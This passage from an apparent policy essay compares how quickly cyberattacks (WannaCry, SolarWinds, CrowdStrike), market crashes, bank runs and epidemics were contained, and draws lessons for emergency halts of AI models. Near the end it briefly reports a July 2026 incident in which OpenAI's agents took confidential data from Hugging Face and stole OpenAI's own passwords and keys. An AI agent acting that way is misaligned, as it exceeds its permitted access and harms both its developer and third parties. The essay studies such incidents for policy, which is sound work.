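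| NotPetya | 27 June 2017, through a back door in place since April | The same day | Victims disconnect their machines | Ukrainian police seize a software company's servers on 4 July | Closed one route for another attack |
| SolarWinds | By January 2019, with tampered updates from March 2020 | December 2020 | Companies disable the back door's web address in mid-December | Order to federal agencies on 13 December | Took the software off civilian federal networks |
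| Microsoft Exchange | January 2021 | January, by a few researchers | Microsoft releases a patch on 2 March | Order to federal agencies on 3 March, FBI clean-up in April | Protected federal servers, then removed hundreds of back doors |
| Colonial Pipeline | 29 April 2021 | 7 May, just before 5 am | The company shuts its pipeline by 6:10 am | Looser limits on fuel truckers' hours on 9 May | Moved more fuel by road |

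### Slammer and NotPetya

Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, a number that a single infection would reach in about two minutes and 20 seconds at that rate. The worm soon slowed itself down by clogging networks, but it still infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic disrupted cash machines and an emergency call centre, and airlines cancelled flights.

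Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, about as quickly as anyone could expect. The traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few essential services needed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, found that the blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine already had the worm. If Slammer had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm. No government could have decided in time to stop the spread, but a patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier protected the machines of owners who installed it.

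NotPetya did most of its damage in a day. Attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to send destructive code to its users, and the code then spread through the networks of multinational companies. The White House later estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Investigators found back doors in M.E.Doc's updates going back to April 2017, so the best chance to prevent the attack came in the ten weeks or so before it, when nobody knew to look for them. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Doing so sooner might have led to earlier sanctions, but it would not have undone the damage.

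### The web address that stopped WannaCry

A few hours mattered far more with WannaCry, a ransomware worm that locked files and demanded payment. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

Marcus Hutchins, the British security researcher who stopped WannaCry, was on holiday that week. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017), he writes that he came home from lunch at about 2:30 and saw reports of attacks on hospitals across the country. He got a copy of the malware from another researcher and ran it on a test machine, where it tried to contact an unregistered web address. Hutchins registered the address, as he had done with several thousand others over the past year, mostly to count infected machines and warn their owners.

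WannaCry was written to quit if it got a response from the web address Hutchins had registered, so new copies stopped before they locked any files. Hutchins didn't find this out until after 6:23 pm. The National Audit Office says he stopped the attack in the evening, perhaps because that is when people realised what he had done.

Registering a web address costs a few dollars, so C in the rule for acting on uncertain evidence was close to zero, and it made sense to act before understanding the program. But Hutchins was also lucky, since an action can look harmless only because nobody knows yet what it will do. One of his employees briefly concluded that registering the address had triggered the ransomware, and Hutchins had to run more tests to be sure that it had stopped it.

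If someone had registered the address at 10 am, many more computers would have escaped infection. Much of the harm became unavoidable within hours, and an available action would have prevented it, so WannaCry fits the first two premises of the argument for emergency power. It doesn't fit the third, because anyone could have taken that action. Three days later, the security company Check Point Research (2017) stopped a new version of WannaCry in the same way.

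Officials helped in ways that did not require the power to give orders. Hutchins saw the first reports on a platform run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which also helped ensure that nobody mistook his server for a criminal one. The FBI helped warn victims abroad.

### Intruders nobody had noticed

Of the six cases, SolarWinds led to the order closest to what supporters of emergency powers have in mind. Russian intelligence had put a back door into updates of Orion, a program that many US agencies used to monitor their networks. The security company FireEye made this public on 13 December 2020. That night, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately and to confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. The order, *ED 21-01*, cites a law that covers "known or reasonably suspected" threats, so CISA didn't have to wait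 for proof. It was the agency's fifth emergency directive under powers that Congress granted in 2015 (CISA, 2020).

Mistakes in the order also carried fairly little risk. It covered too many versions at first, and CISA narrowed the list five days later. In the meantime, agencies lost a network monitoring tool but could still use their networks. CISA also told agencies with the right experts to copy the memory of affected machines before unplugging them, to preserve evidence.

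By then the tampered updates had been in circulation for almost nine months. Issuing the order a day later would have lengthened that period by less than half a percent. That day could still have mattered more than an average one, because the intruders now knew their victims were looking for them and had reason to hide new back doors. But the main failure was in detection. The intruders had been inside SolarWinds since as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. SC Magazine reports that half of the 24 agencies GAO examined said gaps in their logs and network coverage had prevented a quicker response.

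Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, learned it had been attacked when an employee found a ransom note. Mandiant later dated the attackers' first known login to 29 April, eight days earlier. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, Blount (2021), the company's chief executive, told Congress that a control-centre supervisor ordered a halt shortly after learning of the attack. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 am and had closed all 5,500 miles of pipeline 15 minutes later. The shutdown was pre-authorised, because every employee already had the authority to stop work for safety reasons.

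Colonial's shutdown also shows how much harm containment can do. The known damage was to office computers, and the company closed the pipeline because it couldn't tell whether the attackers had reached the controls. It began returning the lines to service on the evening of 12 May, more than five days later, and by then the shutdown had caused panic buying and shortages. The shutdown hurt the public more than the locked files did, though the decision was probably right given what the supervisor knew.

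The company told the FBI that morning, a lag of only hours. The head of CISA later said his agency had not received the technical information it needed to warn others, and he doubted that Colonial would have called it without the FBI. Blount disputed this, according to Breaking Defense (2021). The government took longer to do its most useful work. It loosened transport rules to get fuel moving by road, and a month after the attack the Justice Department recovered most of the $4.4 million ransom, according to Fortune (2021).

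### Cleaning up the Exchange servers

The Microsoft Exchange case is the best example of a government doing what private operators had failed to do. In January and February 2021, hackers used unpublished flaws in this email server software to read messages and install web shells, small programs that would let them back in later. Microsoft's patch closed the flaws but did not remove the shells. The announcement of the patch also prompted other groups of hackers to rush to attack servers that were still unpatched.

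Server owners removed thousands of web shells themselves, but hundreds were still there at the end of March. With a court's permission, the FBI then deleted one group's remaining shells by sending each server a command through the shell itself. The Justice Department (2021) announced the operation on 13 April, 42 days after the patch. It acknowledged that the FBI had not patched the servers or looked for other malicious software.

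Acting two days sooner would have cut those 42 days by 5 percent, while acting a month sooner would have cut them by about 70 percent and might have kept intruders out of some victims' email. But waiting also meant that the FBI had fewer private computers to enter, because some owners cleaned up theirs voluntarily. In mid-March, the FBI would have had to send commands to many more servers, with more chances of breaking something.

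### Who contained the harm

Private operators took the first steps to contain the attack in five of the six cases, although in Slammer's case they acted too late to limit its spread. The exception was SolarWinds, where CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect Orion before FireEye, Microsoft and the web-address company GoDaddy disabled the back door. The order didn't cover thousands of other customers, who had to decide for themselves whether to disconnect Orion.

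Slow detection was the main problem in NotPetya, SolarWinds and Colonial. Exchange is harder to classify because a few researchers noticed the attacks in January and told Microsoft, but most victims knew nothing until March. If the US government had learned of the flaws in January, it could have quietly helped agencies look for intruders. But a public warning before the patch was ready would have alerted more attackers, and defenders could have done little except switch off their email.

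The victims of Slammer and WannaCry failed mainly by not installing patches. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft patched the underlying flaw in March 2017, two months before WannaCry. If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaw much earlier, organisations would have had longer to protect themselves. Such a warning, given months or years before the attacks, may have been the most valuable step any government could have taken in either case.

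### Whether governments were slow because they were weak

Perhaps private operators did most of the containing only because governments could not. An agency with no malware analysts and no authority over private networks will rarely stop an attack, though it might with better staff and stronger powers. The choice of cases may also exaggerate the role of private operators, because an attack that officials stopped on its first morning would probably never have become famous enough to be included here.

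More government power and skill would have helped in some of these cases, but mostly before the emergency. No government could have stopped Slammer within ten minutes without automatic defences already in place. Better monitoring might have exposed the SolarWinds intruders months earlier. GAO found that agencies were slow to share information, and SC Magazine reports that officials largely blamed legal restrictions. Changing those rules would have helped investigators without giving anyone a new power to issue orders to companies.

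The British government ran the health service, so lack of power is a poor explanation for the disruption WannaCry caused in its hospitals. The National Audit Office reported that the health department had received a warning about cyberattacks a year before WannaCry, and that NHS Digital, which looked after the service's computer systems, sent critical alerts about patching in March and April 2017. The head of that office concluded that the health service could have prevented the attack by "following basic IT security best practice". Ministers had about two months in which they could have set a deadline for installing the patch and checked that hospitals met it.

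The objection is stronger for Exchange, where the FBI needed both technical skill and a court's permission to enter private servers. A team with a tested method and a prepared warrant application might have acted weeks sooner. The objection also applies to WannaCry's first morning, when a government analyst could have done what Hutchins did that afternoon. Both cases are good reasons to employ such people and give them clear instructions. If AI makes attacks faster, more of them will resemble Slammer, and preparation will matter more.

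### Harm through a channel built for speed

Fast defences can do great damage. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the update didn't revive them, and about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows software was back online only by 29 July, according to the company's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

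CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company had two ways of sending updates. It tested major updates on its own machines, then with early adopters, and let customers delay installation. The faulty update went through the second channel, which was designed to respond to new threats at "operational speed" and had no such stages. An automatic check failed to catch the error because the check also had a bug.

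CrowdStrike promised to send these updates to a small group first. If it had started with 1 percent of the machines and noticed the problem just as quickly, about 80,000 devices would have crashed instead of eight million, and the rest would have waited about an hour for protection. The delay is usually worth it, but against a worm like Slammer, an update that arrived an hour late would have been useless.

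A similar failure at Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of the world's web traffic, involved an actual kill switch. In December 2025, its engineers were rushing out protection against a newly published flaw. They introduced the main change gradually, but a testing tool interfered, so they turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. For 25 minutes, this caused errors for customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the company's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) says that its staff followed the standard procedure and had used the kill switch many times before, but never on that type of rule. Using it there exposed a mistake that had been in the code for years.

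## Bank runs and market crashes

Finance has the clearest examples of fast official action in a crisis. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, so no one has to make a decision that day. When a large bank is failing, officials decide case by case what to do, often over a single weekend. Of these, only the bank rescues can support the case for giving officials discretion to act within hours.

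### Automatic trading halts

In 1988, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading after a steep fall in prices. The Dow Jones index had fallen 22.6 percent in one day in October 1987. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, an official guide for investors, the current rules measure the fall in the S&P 500 index since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
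|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

A separate rule pauses trading in a single stock for five minutes if the stock's price reaches the edge of a permitted band and stays there for 15 seconds.

The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to Covid-19. The times and prices below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and several large trading firms.

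| Date | Halt began | Time since opening | Lowest point of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | About 4 minutes | −8.01% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | About 6 minutes | −9.58% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 1 second | −12.18% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | About 3 hours 26 minutes | −9.83% |

No official could have made the decision of 16 March in one second. Even prepared staff at the Chicago futures exchange took about a minute. The exchange did not receive the automatic signal, so they waited for the announcement on a conference call and halted trading by hand. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

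The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. However, its members run or use the system, and nobody can observe how the same four days would have gone without halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit stocks and helped to steady the market overall. The finance professor Hui Chen is more sceptical, saying in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning and would probably have been fine without the halts. Even if he is right, halting trading unnecessarily did little harm, because each halt lasted only 15 minutes.

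### Five seconds in Chicago and 45 minutes at Knight Capital

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. A large investor had started an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500, regardless of price. The futures fell 5.1 percent in about 13 minutes, according to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). By then, offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

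At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It has an interest in saying so, and prices might have recovered anyway, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommend short pauses of this kind. Some shares and funds kept falling after the pause, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

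The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger that day because the Dow fell only about 9 percent, and the lowest threshold was then 10 percent. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7 percent.

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had no such brake on its own trading system. In late July 2012, a technician updating the system missed one of its eight servers, leaving old code on it. On 1 August, while handling 212 customer orders, that server sent millions of unwanted orders to the exchanges, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US stock market regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) explains how the company missed several chances to prevent or limit the loss.

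Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way as the eighth.

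Disconnecting the system would have stopped the losses even if no one knew their cause. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. OpenAI's staff faced a similar decision on 27 June 2026, when they let a suspicious test continue. In both cases, stopping required less knowledge than repairing the fault and would have done little damage if the alarm had been false.

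### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

A circuit breaker can also make a fall worse, through what economists call the magnet effect. Investors who expect a halt may sell early because they don't want to be stuck with shares while bad news arrives. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold, which gives others a reason to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with and without a trading halt, and finds that prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold that triggers the halt. The paper then checks the model against trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a halt, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This check can use the many days on which prices fell without reaching the threshold, so it doesn't rely on the few actual halts.

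The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March 2020 without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and that on the four days with halts it fell further after the halt but did not reach 13 percent. This is weak evidence against a magnet effect, which would show up as faster selling before a halt. Prices can keep falling after a halt whether or not the effect exists.

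China's experiment in January 2016 gave a much clearer result. Its rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move in the main index and closed the market for the day after 7 percent. The times in Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* imply that the market closed about six minutes after the first halt ended on 4 January, and about three minutes after it ended on 7 January, within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. Their spokesman said its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

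*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the trading halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to its volatility. A gap of only two percentage points between the triggers for a short pause and a full closure gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The circuit breaker did not start the fall, however, and Chinese shares had also dropped sharply the previous summer, when there was no such rule.

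The first trading halt under the US rules ended at 3:06 pm on 27 October 1997, and a second one closed the market 24 minutes later. Officials decided that the thresholds for halting trading were too low and too close together. The exchanges have changed the thresholds several times since 1988, even though they had decades of daily prices to guide them.

### The weekend rescue of Silicon Valley Bank

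The rescue of depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank that served technology companies, did not follow a set formula. More than 90 percent of the bank's deposits were above the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insurance limit of $250,000, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

| Date in March 2023 (Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
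| Wednesday 8, after the stock market closed | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and a plan to raise $2.25 billion. |
| Thursday 9 | Customers withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. The bank ends the day with a negative cash balance of almost $1 billion. |
| Thursday evening to Friday morning | The bank tells supervisors it expects customers to withdraw more than $100 billion on Friday. |
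| Friday 10, late morning | California's regulator closes the bank and the FDIC takes control. Insured customers are due to get their money by Monday morning, but the others would have to wait for part of theirs. |
| Friday 10, later | Signature Bank in New York loses about a fifth of its deposits within hours. |
| Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 | The FDIC looks for a buyer while officials discuss a guarantee. |
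| Sunday 12, 6:15 pm | The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announce that all depositors at both banks will have access to all their money on Monday. The Federal Reserve also offers other banks new emergency loans. |

The deadline came from the way banks work. A bank lends out most of its deposits and can't get the money back at short notice without selling assets at a loss. Suppose customers have deposited $100 million and the bank could raise only $80 million in a hurry. If everyone asks for their money, the bank will pay the first customers in full and run out before it reaches the last. So even customers who think the bank is sound should withdraw if they expect others to. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual took about ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion. Silicon Valley Bank lost two and a half times as much in a day, because its customers followed the news online and could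 move money from their phones.

Closing the bank on Friday stopped that run, but officials had only until Monday to prevent others. H(t), the share of the harm that an action at time t would still prevent, was nearly flat from Friday evening to Sunday evening and would then have fallen steeply. An announcement at 10 am on Sunday would have achieved little more than one at 6:15 pm. Waiting until 10 am on Monday could have been disastrous, because customers of other banks would already have been withdrawing their deposits.

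This case meets the first three premises of the argument for emergency power better than any AI incident so far. Much of the harm could have become unavoidable within hours, a guarantee could prevent it, and only the government could make a guarantee that everyone would believe. Signature's losses on Friday make it likely that runs would have spread on Monday, though nobody can prove it. Even so, officials announced the guarantee more than two days after closing the bank.

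### Bear Stearns, Lehman and Credit Suisse

Bear Stearns, a New York investment bank, had about $18 billion in cash and easily sold assets on Monday 10 March 2008 and about $2 billion by Thursday night. On Friday, the Federal Reserve lent it enough, through JPMorgan Chase, to survive until the weekend. On Sunday, JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear for $2 a share, with the Federal Reserve financing up to $30 billion of Bear's assets. The contract seemed rushed. It turned out that JPMorgan might have to guarantee Bear's trades even if Bear's shareholders rejected the sale, which helped the shareholders raise the price to $10 a share a week later.

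Six months later, officials and bank executives spent another weekend trying to save Lehman Brothers. The most promising buyer, Barclays, withdrew on Sunday after British regulators would not waive a required shareholder vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September, and the panic spread to money market funds and the insurer AIG. Federal Reserve officials later said they could not legally lend to Lehman because it lacked enough good collateral. The economist Laurence Ball argues that it had enough. Officials met their deadline, but Lehman still collapsed because it had neither a buyer nor a loan.

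The Swiss government had time to prepare for trouble at Credit Suisse. Clients had moved more than 100 billion francs out of the bank in the last three months of 2022. After its shares plunged on Wednesday 15 March 2023, the Swiss central bank offered to lend Credit Suisse up to 50 billion francs, but withdrawals continued. By Sunday evening, the government had arranged for its rival UBS to buy Credit Suisse for about 3 billion francs, using an emergency decree to avoid shareholder votes.

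As part of the rescue, the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to wipe out about 16 billion francs of its bonds. The holders of these bonds received nothing, while shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received 3 billion francs. Thousands of investors sued. In October 2025, more than two and a half years after the rescue, the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the order was unlawful because it lacked a sufficient legal basis. The bond contracts allowed a write-down if the bank was about to fail, but the court found that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. FINMA said it would appeal.

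The emergency loans had to be ready by Monday, but it is less clear that officials had to wipe out the bonds permanently by then. Doing so strengthened the bank that UBS was buying, so they may have believed the sale depended on it. But the ruling shows the danger of attaching a permanent measure to an urgent weekend decision, which courts may then spend years reviewing.

### What made the rescues fast

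A 1991 law already allowed the FDIC to protect uninsured depositors when a bank's failure threatened the financial system, so American officials didn't have to ask Congress for new powers in March 2023. The law required two-thirds votes by the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, followed by a decision by the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president. Congress's auditors then had to review the decision. Several people could have blocked the guarantee, but they agreed to it over a weekend.

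The FDIC had also handled almost 500 bank failures between 2008 and 2013, usually by closing a bank on a Friday and reopening its branches under new control on Monday. Its staff had practice separating insured from uninsured deposits, keeping cash machines working and looking for a buyer.

Silicon Valley Bank was poorly prepared for a run. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, in 2022 the bank did not test its ability to borrow from the central bank, and during the run it could not move its securities quickly enough to borrow against them. Stock exchanges, by contrast, rehearse a market-wide halt four times a year.

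Supervisors had detailed information about Silicon Valley Bank, including its deposits, losses and risk controls. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The information helped officials understand the emergency quickly, but they had not used it to get the bank's problems fixed while there was still plenty of time.

### Closing every bank in 1933

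A government can sometimes gain the time it needs by closing banks. In February 1933, Michigan's governor closed all the banks in his state to stop a run. This frightened people elsewhere, who withdrew their money before their own states could close banks too, much as investors sell before a trading halt. By the time Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March, most states had closed or restricted their banks.

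Early on 6 March, Roosevelt closed every bank in the country. He relied on a 1917 law about trading with wartime enemies, which was a doubtful basis for closing banks in peacetime. On 9 March, Congress approved his action and passed a law for reopening the banks. Banks that officials judged sound began to reopen on 13 March, and within about two weeks Americans had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded.

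The national closure worked better than Michigan's partly because no banks were open elsewhere for customers to withdraw money from. It also gave officials a week to prepare. They couldn't examine thousands of banks thoroughly in that time, so the new law may have mattered more than the inspections, since it let the Federal Reserve supply banks with as much cash as they needed. The pause also did serious harm. Businesses could not pay workers or suppliers normally, and thousands of banks did not reopen that month.

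### How far the comparison with AI goes

Halting a model resembles halting trade in that both can stop harm before anyone understands it, and both are easy to reverse if the halt is short. An order can also cover one model, just as the single-stock rule covers one company. A model halt could end at a time known in advance, as a trading halt does. If officials had to justify each extension, they would have a reason to investigate quickly, and a false alarm would do less damage.

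Bank regulators can work through the weekend while customers wait for Monday, but AI agents keep working at weekends, when fewer people may be watching them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face on a Saturday and stole hundreds of OpenAI's own passwords and keys on a Sunday (both days in UTC). A government dealing with such an incident has no fixed hour to aim for, and may not know whether the important deadline has already passed.

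AI incidents also have no equivalent of deposit insurance. A guarantee can stop a bank run if people believe it, because fear of other people's withdrawals is a large part of the problem. A government promise to compensate victims of an AI agent might calm the public, but it would not stop the agent. Someone would still have to cut off its computers, access or money.

AI officials also have less information than bank supervisors. American banks file regular financial reports, and examiners can inspect their records. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, but the government can't learn from those tests what a developer's agents are doing today. In July, law enforcement learned of the break-in from the victim, who did not know whose model was responsible. A government that acted within an hour on so little information could halt the wrong model.

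A suitable trigger for AI would be hard to choose because no measure of an AI system's danger is comparable to the S&P 500, a single public number recalculated every second. Developers could set narrower limits, such as how much money an agent may spend or how much data it may send out, and connect them to an automatic stop. Knight had a similar limit of $2 million but never connected it to its trading system.

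A halt also might not stop every AI model. In a market-wide trading halt, all US stock exchanges stop together, and in 1933 every bank closed. An order to one developer would leave rival models running, and it would not affect a stolen copy on a foreign server. Customers would find an AI halt harder to plan around, too. Investors expect the market to close every afternoon, while a hospital that uses an AI model may need it all night.

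The magnet effect could also appear in AI, although nobody has measured it there. A developer that expected an order to stop training might rush to finish, and a thief who expected a seizure might publish the stolen weights. A company might also delay reporting a problem if the report automatically led to a long shutdown. A short initial halt would weaken these incentives, unless it usually led to a much longer one, as China's 15-minute pauses did.

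## Epidemics

Infectious diseases can spread much as a self-copying AI system would, with each case producing more. Even so, the main legal deadlines for reporting outbreaks allow governments days. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers nearly every country, give a government 48 hours to assess an urgent report of disease. If the event could become an international emergency, the government then has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization. A government can therefore take three days and still comply. In early 2020, Covid-19 infections could more than double in that time.

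Three days is fast compared with reporting before countries adopted the current rules in 2005. People in southern China began falling ill with SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003. The rules then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The current rules also let WHO follow up unofficial reports and ask a government to respond within 24 hours, so a government that fears losing trade and tourists gains less by staying silent.

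### How quickly health services respond

A newer target, 7-1-7, gives health services seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the public health authorities and seven more to complete the early response. That response consists of seven actions, including starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the public. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022.

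| Stage | Target | Median | Longest | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | Same day | 24 days | 71% |
| Early response complete | 7 days | 8 days | 72 days | 49% |

Only 11 of the 41 events, or 27 percent, met all three targets. In 80 percent of cases the authorities took the first action within a day of hearing about the event, so slow decisions do not seem to have been the main problem. The authorities took longer to finish responding, most often because they lacked money, laboratory results, medicines or protective equipment. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, and the most common obstacle to notification was that whoever had found the problem did not tell the right authority. Bochner and colleagues cite a Nigerian fund for investigating outbreaks, which cut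 the median response time from six days to two by making money available in advance.

Six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met the full target, but none of the ten outbreaks of measles, polio and yellow fever did, even though measles spreads far more easily between people than Lassa fever. Health workers may watch more closely for the diseases that frighten them most, though these outbreaks are too few to establish that.

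The countries chose which events to include, and officials assessed their own performance. Bochner and colleagues also did not test whether meeting the target saved lives. A larger study in Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, covered 1,435 events in 2024 and 2025, and half met the full target. Notification was on time in 73 percent of events, compared with 85 percent for detection and 83 percent for response. None of the events in hotels met the full target. Hotels have an obvious reason to keep an outbreak quiet, but another explanation may be that guests go home before they fall ill.

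### Three months to contain SARS

Singapore contained SARS in 2003 despite a slow start. A woman who had caught the disease in a Hong Kong hotel entered a Singapore hospital on 1 March, before doctors there knew it existed. She infected about 20 people. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March, and Singapore began sending all suspected SARS patients to one hospital on 22 March. Two days later, it started ordering people who had been in contact with patients to stay at home. The virus still reached other hospitals and a wholesale market, which the government closed in April. By the time WHO took Singapore off its list of affected areas on 31 May, 238 people had fallen ill and 33 had died.

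The main measures against SARS came three weeks after the first patient entered hospital, and they still worked. People with SARS rarely infected anyone before they had symptoms, and they were most infectious around the second week of illness. Doctors who found and isolated patients within a few days of their falling ill could therefore prevent most of the infections those patients would have caused. Isolating the first patient immediately would have saved lives, but the hospital would have had to recognise a disease that nobody had yet described.

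### What a week cost in Covid-19

Covid-19 was much harder to contain because people could pass it on before they felt ill. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* estimated a spreading rate of 0.41 a day and a recovery rate of 0.12 a day in the early German outbreak. The difference is a growth rate of 0.29 a day, at which infections double about every 2.4 days (ln 2 ÷ 0.29). The table shows how many more people would be infected because of a delay, at that growth rate and at a slower one.

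| Doubling time | One hour's delay | One day's delay | One week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 days | 1% more | 34% more | 7.6 times as many |
| 7 days | 0.4% more | 10% more | Twice as many |

Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University estimated how many COVID-19 deaths the United States would have avoided if transmission had started to fall a week earlier in March 2020. They modeled the virus's spread within and between counties, using reported cases, deaths and travel data to estimate how far transmission fell each day after 15 March. They then ran the model again with the same fall beginning on 8 March. According to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*, the earlier start would have prevented 32,335 deaths by 3 May, or 49 percent of the total. Starting two weeks earlier would have prevented 91 percent.

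If infections double about once a week, acting a week sooner should prevent about half the deaths. In the New York area, acting a week sooner would have prevented 78 percent of deaths, which implies that infections there doubled about every three days. A single national deadline would therefore have been too late for New York or earlier than some other places needed.

These figures are less certain than they look. Adam's *Counting the Lives Saved by Lockdowns—and Lost to Slow Action* reported that the first version of the study estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths. The model assumes that people would have complied just as well on 8 March, when they had seen fewer deaths and had less reason to be afraid. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* criticised the study for treating all the restrictions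 as one package, so it can't show which of them needed to come sooner. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of these orders generally had only a modest effect on how soon cases and deaths peaked, although regions that acted late took much longer to reach their peak. However, an early order can save many lives without bringing the peak forward.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* states that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier, and that modelling shows this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement as the inquiry's chair, Hallett puts the reduction at 48 percent. On average, each hour of that week's delay led to about 137 deaths. Ministers would have had good reason to work through the night, but a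 decision made at noon would have prevented almost as many deaths as one made that morning.

The estimate that an earlier lockdown could have saved 23,000 lives came from modelling done in 2021, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, and it covers only the first wave. Some of the people saved might have died in a later wave. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, the researchers Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object that the inquiry presented a model's output as fact. The model came from the team of Neil Ferguson, who had advised the government. The statistician Simon Wood has argued from death records that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began, because people had already changed their behaviour. If he is right, an earlier lockdown would have saved fewer lives than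 the inquiry estimated, but earlier voluntary measures might have saved many.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry thinks that earlier voluntary measures might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. It blames much of the delay on limited testing, which hid how far the virus had spread. BBC News reports its finding that scientific advisers had not recommended abandoning containment by 12 March because they did not know it had already failed. Slow decisions also contributed. The inquiry says it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated, but the lockdown did not begin until 23 March.

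*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* argues that an epidemic growing as quickly as early Covid-19 leaves "effectively no time to learn about the disease" before a decision. A government could still spend a day checking its figures. But by mid-March, waiting for more evidence would have been a mistake, even under a rule that gives serious weight to false alarms. The alarm was close to 100 percent likely to be true, and another week's delay would have made nearly half the deaths unavoidable.

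### The swine flu programme of 1976

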